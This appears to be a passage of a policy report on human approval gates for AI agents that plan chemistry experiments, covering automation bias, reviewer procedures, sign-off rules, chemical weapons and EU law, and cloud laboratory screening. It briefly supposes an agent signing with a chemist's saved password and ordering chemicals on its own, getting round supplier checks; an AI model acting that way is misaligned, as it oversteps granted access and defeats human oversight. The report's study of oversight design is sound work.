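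Requests can also be too frequent or too vague for reviewers to make a proper decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of AI agents damaging people's files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the action would do. It might, for example, show the name of a script but not the commands inside it. A request to "run protocol 14" has the same fault if the chemist can't see what it will do to the mixture.

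### When reviewers trust the software too much

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a computer's output instead of checking for oneself. It leads people to miss problems the software didn't flag and to act on warnings that are wrong. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) measured both effects in 120 medical students in the last two years of their degrees. Each student prescribed drugs for nine imaginary patients. Every case included one drug the patient should not have received.

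In some cases the software correctly warned about the dangerous drug. In others it gave no warning about that drug and a false warning about a safe one. The remaining cases had no warnings.

| Software | Cases where students missed the dangerous drug | Cases where students left out the safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| No warnings | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct warning | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong warning | 77.8% | 64.3% |

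The researchers had told the students that the warnings were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the drug reference built into the software. Most students still missed the dangerous drug when the software failed to flag it.

Despite these figures, software could still help people catch errors. If the rates stayed the same whatever the software's accuracy, warnings would reduce missed errors as long as they were correct in more than about 41% of cases. With software that was right 90% of the time, students would miss about 15% of the dangerous drugs instead of 49%, though about half of the remaining misses would come from the 10% of cases where the software was wrong.

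The same could happen with a language model's review of a synthesis plan. A chemist who saw ChemTriage's mistaken approval of the plan with the missing concentration might be less likely to notice the omission than one who saw only the plan and the records.

Wrong suggestions also mislead experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of the most experienced readers fell from 82% to 46%, and that of the least experienced from 80% to 20%. Nearly a third of the suggestions in the main test were wrong, far more than in a real system. In another trial, of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, wrong advice from a language model still made their reasoning less accurate. The trial had no untrained group,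 so it can't show whether the course reduced the effect.

AI can still improve experts' work overall. Sánchez also reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it.

### How far does this apply to chemists?

People take more care over work that matters to them. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks that matched their real work. A chemist who would have to clean up after a failed reaction may therefore check a plan more carefully than Yan's participants checked a pretend purchase.

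The New York clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders and about 1,000 drug warnings a year, while a chemist who approves whole plans might see a few hundred plans. Repetition would be less of a problem for the chemist, but each plan has more details to miss. A chemist checking an unfamiliar reaction may also have no equivalent of a drug reference that gives a settled answer, and so could depend more on the software.

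It is reasonable to expect the same kinds of error in chemistry, but the percentages from medicine shouldn't be used to predict how often they will happen. In a study cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 36 people supervising a coding agent felt confident while missing defects that produced no visible failure. They ran general checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal a particular fault. A chemist could make the same mistake by confirming that a plan is complete and correctly formatted without working out how much heat the reaction will give off.

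### Fewer and better-chosen requests

Some evidence from real workplaces supports reducing uninformative requests. In a before-and-after study cited by Ancker and colleagues, pharmacists overrode 93% of alerts before their hospital retired irrelevant ones and 86% of the remaining alerts afterwards. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reviews other ways to reduce alert fatigue, such as ranking alerts by severity and requiring clinicians to give a reason before overriding serious ones. So far, single-site studies have shown only that these measures are feasible.

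A chemistry laboratory could start by reducing repetition in reviews. For instance, when a plan has been corrected, the laboratory could show the reviewer only what has changed and what the change affects.

The choice of agent may also affect how much review is needed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. A laboratory that compared only their accuracy would have missed this difference.

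### Evidence before the recommendation

People rely less on AI when they make their own decision before seeing its recommendation, according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which summarises several experiments on this question. A laboratory could have the chemist look at the plan and the records, enter a provisional decision and name the main hazard before the software shows its verdict. If the verdict differed from the chemist's decision, the chemist would have to resolve the difference before signing.

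No one appears to have tested this procedure with chemists, and it takes longer than clicking "approve". Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that people may dislike systems that make them less reliant on AI. It therefore makes sense to use the procedure for plans that could injure someone and skip it for cheap, harmless reactions.

Explanations are a less dependable remedy. *Trusting the Tool* reports that they can increase over-reliance, but tend to reduce it when checking the AI's answer is much easier than solving the problem alone. A chemist can easily check a link to the certificate that gives a solution's measured concentration, but checking a fluent paragraph about why the reaction should be safe may take as much work as assessing the reaction from scratch.

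A better display may not be enough either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Designers should therefore measure how many errors reviewers catch, not only how quickly they work or how much they like the display.

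Reviewers should also be able to correct a plan easily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra effort.

### Planted test cases

A laboratory can find out what its reviewers miss by occasionally giving them a plan with a known fault. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) proposes a similar procedure for testing an AI's judgement, using an example from organic chemistry. Someone works out the right answer independently, keeps a verified copy, and then introduces a single error into another copy. A laboratory could prepare plans for its human reviewers the same way.

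A laboratory could measure the share of harmful steps that its reviewers stop by planting plans that contain such steps. Otherwise, it has to guess that share when it decides whether a gate is worth having. It would need many planted plans. If a reviewer caught eight out of ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 94%. With 80 caught out of 100, the range narrows to between 71% and 87%. A small laboratory would have to combine results from several reviewers or several years to get enough. Any laboratory should also include plans it knows are sound, to measure how often reviewers hold plans unnecessarily.

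The software must block a plan with a planted fault from running even if the reviewer approves it. The faults should resemble real ones, such as a missing measurement or an undersized vessel, since reviewers would soon learn to recognise artificial ones.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses a planted fault could be given a break, a different task or more training. They did not test whether planted faults keep people attentive, and they warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance that employers could misuse. Reviewers should know in advance that the laboratory plants faults and what it will do with the results.

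### Rotation and time for review

Both Yu and colleagues and Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, but neither group tested it. The evidence that it would help is mixed. The code reviewers became more approving as they gained experience with agents, which rotation might counteract, but the clinicians showed no general decline in their response to new reminders. Rotation also has a drawback in chemistry, because the next reviewer may know less about the reaction or the equipment. A laboratory with only two qualified reviewers may have little room to rotate them.

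People could instead spend part of their time planning experiments without an agent, which might preserve the skills they need to judge an agent's plans. One study reviewed by Sánchez followed 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland before and after AI became a routine part of their work. In procedures done without AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% after. The study had no comparison group, so changes in the patients or the time of year could also explain the drop.

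Little direct evidence supports setting aside time for review. In the prescribing experiment, interruptions had no measurable effect on the students' errors, and the study of clinicians found no effect of overall workload. But neither study tested whether people caught more mistakes when given protected time. Mitchell and colleagues also propose enforced breaks and shifts, but did not test them.

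Protected time for review is different from a long wait for a decision. As code reviewers' comments became fewer and shorter, their median response time rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because requests spent longer in a queue. A manager can plan for the time the review itself takes. Six plans a day at 20 minutes each need two hours of a chemist's time. If the chemist has only one hour, it is safer to leave three plans as drafts until the next day than to give all six half the attention they need.

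## Who may sign off, and what do law and institutions require?

Even a careful reviewer can be the wrong person to approve a step. A chemist who knows the reaction well may lose a contract if the experiment doesn't run, while a safety officer with no stake in the experiment may know little about the reaction. The law specifies who must authorise some kinds of work, and the laboratory has to choose who approves the rest.

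### What a signatory needs

A signatory needs to be competent to judge the particular hazard. Someone who has made dyes for twenty years may be unable to judge a reaction under high pressure, and neither skill helps much in recognising a customer with bad intentions. Authorising people for named kinds of work, such as heat-releasing reactions up to one litre, is therefore better than keeping a single list of approvers.

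The signatory also needs the authority to refuse. A student who reviews a supervisor's plan may have that authority formally but not in practice. A refusal should stand until someone equally competent has examined the reason for it, so that a manager can't bypass it by asking a more agreeable reviewer. Signatories need enough working time to do the reviews.

Keeping approvers independent of those who gain from approval is harder, because the person who uses an agent usually also supervises it. Mitchell and colleagues point out that such users have to pursue their own goal while judging whether each of the agent's steps is safe. They add that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but rarely address whether anyone could realistically do it at every decision.

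The approver's independence from the user matters most for preventing misuse, because a dishonest user would approve their own plan. In *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024), the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, a US public-private partnership, discusses letting the user of a design model weigh a design's hazards against its benefits, but notes that this kind of human involvement is more relevant to safety than to security.

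Organisations often have little evidence that their reviewers meet these conditions. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies that have to document human oversight tend to point to an organisation chart and assume that is enough. A chart shows who reports to whom, but training records, time set aside for reviews and examples of plans that the reviewer refused would be more convincing.

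### One signature or two?

| Who signs | What they know best | Main weakness | Work they could approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| The experimenter | The purpose and the history of the reaction | Gains from approval and may overlook their own assumptions | Cheap, harmless runs inside limits that someone else has set |
| A second chemist | The chemistry | Often has the same training, and may not want to hold up a colleague | Unfamiliar reactions of low hazard |
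| A safety officer | Heat, pressure, exposure, waste and legal duties | May not notice that the product is the wrong molecule | Hazardous processes and larger batches, with a chemist |
| A committee | Several fields, including the customer's purpose | Slow, and each member may rely on the others | New kinds of work, dual-use projects and the limits of long campaigns |

A committee that meets once a month can decide which kinds of work the laboratory accepts and which limits apply. It meets too rarely to approve an experiment planned for the same day, so it can leave individual plans to the other signatories.

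Two signatures protect a laboratory better than one only if both people review the plan carefully. Suppose that one reviewer alone stops 60% of harmful plans. Two such reviewers who make independent mistakes, and can each stop a plan, would together stop 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 84%. But each may relax because the other will also check. If this reduced each person's rate to 35%, the pair would stop only about 58%, slightly fewer than one careful reviewer. Each would need to stop about 37% for the pair to match that reviewer. A second signature also adds delays. If each reviewer wrongly holds 10% of sound plans, two independent reviewers would hold 19%.

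The second signature therefore adds most when the two signatories have different knowledge and each records a decision before seeing the other's. It also makes misuse harder, because a dishonest signatory would need an accomplice. That protection disappears if one signatory can log in as the other, or if both report to the same person who wants the work done.

### Rules that already bind the chemistry

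The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lists chemicals in three schedules, and member states must declare them and allow inspections to varying degrees. Schedule 1 covers chemical weapons and close precursors with little or no peaceful use, Schedule 2 covers chemicals with some commercial uses, and Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in large quantities.

The Convention's definition of a chemical weapon is much wider than its schedules. NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's national authority for the Convention, explains that the definition includes any toxic chemical or precursor unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. Chlorine, for example, is on none of the schedules and water companies use it as a disinfectant, but it becomes a chemical weapon if someone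 plans to gas people with it. The criterion also covers new toxic molecules generated with a design program.

Automated list matching can't apply this test, because the answer depends on intent and amount. A reviewer who approves work with a toxic substance should therefore record the purpose and the quantity that purpose justifies.

The Convention binds states, which must make their own laws for people and companies. According to NACWC's *Information About the Convention*, states must ensure that anyone who develops, produces, transfers or uses toxic chemicals and their precursors does so only for peaceful purposes. National laws can also apply abroad. India's *Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* covers Indian citizens outside the country and the foreign branches and subsidiaries of Indian companies. An Indian chemist in Singapore who sends an AI agent's plan to a cloud laboratory in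 a third country would still be bound by Indian law, as well as by local laws.

Working with controlled drugs requires a licence. In the United States, people who make or study them must generally register with the Drug Enforcement Administration, and a registration covers particular activities at a particular place. A customer's registration therefore doesn't automatically cover the cloud laboratory that does the work. Software can compare the substance, address and expiry date on a licence with those in the plan, but the AI agent can't hold the licence.

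Workplace law comes closest to requiring an approval gate. Under the US laboratory standard, 29 CFR 1910.1450, employers whose staff use hazardous chemicals must write a chemical hygiene plan. The plan must specify when an operation needs prior approval from the employer or the employer's designee. The employer decides when approval is needed, so it could require approval whenever an AI agent proposes an unfamiliar reaction.

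A separate US standard, 29 CFR 1910.119, covers processes that hold large amounts of highly hazardous chemicals. It requires written procedures for managing changes, including how the employer authorises them. An agent's proposal to change an ingredient or raise a temperature beyond the established limits needs the same authorisation as an engineer's. The employer must also have a team analyse the hazards, and at least one member must have experience of that specific process.

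In the European Union, Directive 98/24/EC allows a new activity with hazardous chemicals to begin only after the employer has assessed the risk and taken the necessary precautions. An agent that switches to a different reaction overnight may well have started a new activity. The assessment for a campaign should therefore cover everything the agent can choose, or the software should limit the agent to what the assessment covers.

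Rules on electronic signatures govern how a person records a decision. The US rule, 21 CFR Part 11, applies to electronic records that the Food and Drug Administration requires, such as manufacturing records for a medicine, so it doesn't cover most early research. It has several requirements that would suit an approval gate anywhere:

- The signed record shows the signer's name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval or authorship.
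- The signature is linked to its record so that nobody can copy it to another by ordinary means.
- Each signature belongs to one person. Unless it uses biometrics, it needs at least two components, such as a user name and a password.
- An audit trail records each change with its time and preserves the earlier entry.

An agent that signed with a chemist's saved password would violate Part 11, which allows only the genuine owner to use a signature. But a signature that complies with Part 11 doesn't show whether the chemist read the plan.

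These rules attach duties to substances, workplaces and records, and to the people and organisations responsible for them, rather than to AI agents. Using an agent therefore exempts no one and usually adds no duties. One advantage is that lawmakers don't need to rewrite the rules for every new model. However, some of the rules work best when the same person designs an experiment, buys the materials and handles them, and an agent combined with a cloud laboratory can remove the need for one person to do all three.

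### Does the EU AI Act require an approval gate?

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires providers to design the systems it classifies as high-risk so that people can oversee them. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. In a chemistry laboratory, a button that also switched off the cooling would be unlikely to meet this requirement.

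Article 14 requires that people be able to intervene, but it requires their advance confirmation only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. In that case, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. A laboratory could therefore comply with Article 14 without an approval gate, by monitoring an agent and stopping it when necessary.

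The organisation that uses a high-risk system also has duties, listed on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. They include assigning oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Time might count as support, but the list doesn't mention independence. The organisation must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, tell workers before it introduces the system, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk.

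None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The main ones were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets two new dates, one for each route by which a system can become high-risk:

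| Route to high-risk status | Example | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Use in an area listed in Annex III of the Act | Software that ranks job applicants | 2 December 2027 |
| Being a safety component of a product under EU product laws listed in Annex I, or being such a product itself, where that law requires an outside assessment | Software that prevents a dangerous fault in a medical device | 2 August 2028 |

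Systems on the market by the relevant date fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

Most chemistry agents will probably never be high-risk. According to the legal news site Mondaq, the areas in Annex III include biometrics, education, employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, but not chemistry. The other route to high-risk status depends on the system's intended purpose. Under the Omnibus, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant only for automation or for optimising performance don't qualify. An agent that searches for a higher yield would therefore not qualify, but an AI program that monitors a reactor and prevents overheating might.

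The rules for laboratory robots are more complicated. The Omnibus moved machinery into a part of Annex I where most of the Act doesn't apply directly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the change, explains that the European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery regulation. These are due to apply by 2 August 2028. The machinery regulation excludes equipment specially designed and built for research and used temporarily in a laboratory, so some experimental robots will fall outside these rules as well.

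The European Commission is also preparing guidance on which AI systems count as high-risk. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) came out in May and will not be binding even when final, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* reports no formal timetable for adopting them. According to another law firm, Arthur Cox, the draft covers agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. A company might therefore be unable to avoid the rules by splitting a safety function among several agents.

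### The research exclusion

The amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* page excludes from the Act any AI system or model "specifically developed" and put into use for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. It also excludes research and testing on an AI system before its release, except for tests in real-world conditions.

The words "specifically" and "sole" narrow the first exclusion. An agent that a university builds only to plan its own experiments would probably qualify, but a general-purpose assistant that a chemist also uses for email would not, even while it is planning a reaction. Recital 25 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) confirms that other AI systems remain subject to the Act when used for research. Harder cases include a research agent built on a general-purpose model, or one that a company later uses to run commercial production.

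Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight only for systems that are high-risk and not excluded from the Act. Most chemistry agents are not high-risk, so for now the directive on hazardous chemicals matters much more than the AI Act to an EU laboratory deciding where to put its approval gates.

### What has the chemical weapons watchdog recommended?

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Convention, set up a working group on AI for 2025. Its 15 members came from the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, universities and industry. The group's final report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), makes 16 recommendations, most of them addressed to the OPCW itself.

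The group acknowledges that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, but suggests that it could still contribute to certification standards. The group also recommends that the OPCW monitor automated laboratories, keep a list of companies that offer AI tools for planning syntheses, and work with member states to develop indicators of misuse. These could include unusual query patterns, or requests for toxic chemicals without a legitimate context.

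Remote laboratories are a particular concern because inspectors have traditionally watched for purchases of chemicals and equipment. A customer who designs a molecule with software and has a cloud laboratory make it may buy neither. The group therefore sees a growing role for controls inside the digital service, such as user authentication, logs and checks on submitted jobs. These recommendations are sensible, but they don't legally bind laboratories or software companies.

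The group also recommends an approval gate for the OPCW's own work. It wants AI to extract data from the declarations that governments submit about their chemical activities, with experts able to edit and approve every record. A mistake in these records could mislead inspectors.

### Gates outside the laboratory

Before checking any experiment, a cloud laboratory can confirm a customer's identity and employer and ask what the work is for. It can then look for requests that don't fit the stated purpose. The OPCW group encourages cloud laboratories to make these checks, know the relevant control lists and have an internal procedure for suspicious requests. It cites a study by the research organisation RAND that identified 15 organisations running cloud laboratories. With so few operators, a common standard looks achievable, but a customer rejected by one laboratory could still try another unless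 the operators share warnings.

Customer screening is largely voluntary for these laboratories, but laws can make parts of it compulsory, for instance if the work involves a controlled drug or if sending a product or technical data abroad requires an export licence. The OPCW group notes that remote experiments may involve transferring both materials and technology, so an operator may need to check exports even when the customer receives only data.

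Under Regulation (EU) 2019/1148, a business that sells restricted explosives precursors to a professional buyer must ask for proof of identity, the buyer's trade and the intended use. It must also report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. For ordinary laboratory chemicals, many suppliers sell only to verified institutions by company policy. An agent with purchasing rights can weaken this check if the supplier sees a trusted university account and doesn't know that the agent chose the order by itself. In that case, the university should have its own approval gate for purchases.

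AI developers can also control who uses a sensitive model. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey, lists access control as one of five current practices, along with filtering training data, training models to behave safely, monitoring use, and testing models before release. With vetted access, a developer gives approved researchers capabilities that it withholds from the public. This could help chemists who work on antidotes or pesticides, because their legitimate questions often resemble misuse.

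The developers of two biology models have tried to balance access and caution. Google DeepMind first offered AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and the molecules that bind to them, only through an online service limited to ten submissions a day. EBRC reports that many academics objected because the restriction prevented proper peer review. DeepMind then released code for non-commercial use and let academics apply for the trained model. The developers of ESM3, a protein-design model, published the smallest of three versions and made the larger ones available on request.

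These decisions usually cover many uses by a person or institution. A laboratory still has to review the experiment itself, because a vetted researcher can make a mistake or pass their account to someone else. EBRC doubts that every developer will adopt safeguards, and sees this as a reason to secure equipment, materials and laboratory services.

AI developers can sometimes see misuse that a laboratory can't. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* discusses a September 2026 report from Anthropic on attempts to misuse its models, including several cases of biological research with possible harmful uses. Anthropic reported it had disrupted the activity in each case and shared information with authorities and other companies where appropriate. The report covers only activity that Anthropic detected, so it can't show how much misuse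 Anthropic missed.

| Gate or check | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences for controlled drugs, and national controls on scheduled chemicals | Mandatory, with details that vary by country |
| Risk assessment before new work with hazardous chemicals | Mandatory in the EU |
| Prior approval of laboratory operations | US employers must define when it is needed |
| Checks on buyers of restricted explosives precursors | Mandatory in the EU |
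| Checks on buyers of ordinary laboratory chemicals | Mostly voluntary |
| Customer screening by cloud laboratories | Mostly voluntary, unless licensing or export law applies |
| Vetted access to AI models | Generally a company's own policy |
| Human oversight of high-risk AI | EU duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 and will rarely cover chemistry agents |
| Human approval of an agent's plan | Voluntary, unless a licence or safety rule requires it for that work |

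### When several organisations share the work

Suppose a start-up in Boston uses an agent built on another company's model, and the agent sends a synthesis plan to a cloud laboratory in Germany. The start-up knows what the product is for. The laboratory knows its equipment and can see the submitted plan, but perhaps not the conversation that produced it. The model's developer may be able to see the conversation, but not what is loaded on the machine. Each could reasonably assume that another has screened the work for misuse.

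Some duties are still clear. The laboratory must protect its workers no matter who wrote the plan, and it can't transfer that duty to a customer by contract. It must also hold any licence required for the substances on its site.

Responsibility for the agent is less clear. The AI Act distinguishes a provider, which develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, from a deployer, which uses a system under its own authority. The Act can apply to companies outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU. The start-up looks like the deployer here, while the laboratory may not know that an agent wrote the instructions. If the laboratory offered customers an agent under its own brand, it could be the provider. But if the agent isn't high-risk, Articles 14 and 26 give neither company a duty of human oversight, whatever its role.

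Deciding who pays after an accident may also be difficult. A new EU product liability directive, 2024/2853, treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured technician could therefore have a claim against a software maker, but would generally have to show that the product was defective and caused the injury. That could be hard if the model suggested a poor temperature, the agent's software left out a warning and the laboratory's reviewer approved the result.

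A contract can settle much of this beforehand. It could make the start-up responsible for an accurate statement of purpose, and require the laboratory to approve the hazards and screen the request independently. It should also specify who can stop a run, who must be told when the agent or its model changes, and how long each company keeps its records. If the start-up's chemist has already approved the plan, the laboratory should ask for the signed version and the supporting evidence, then make its own decision.
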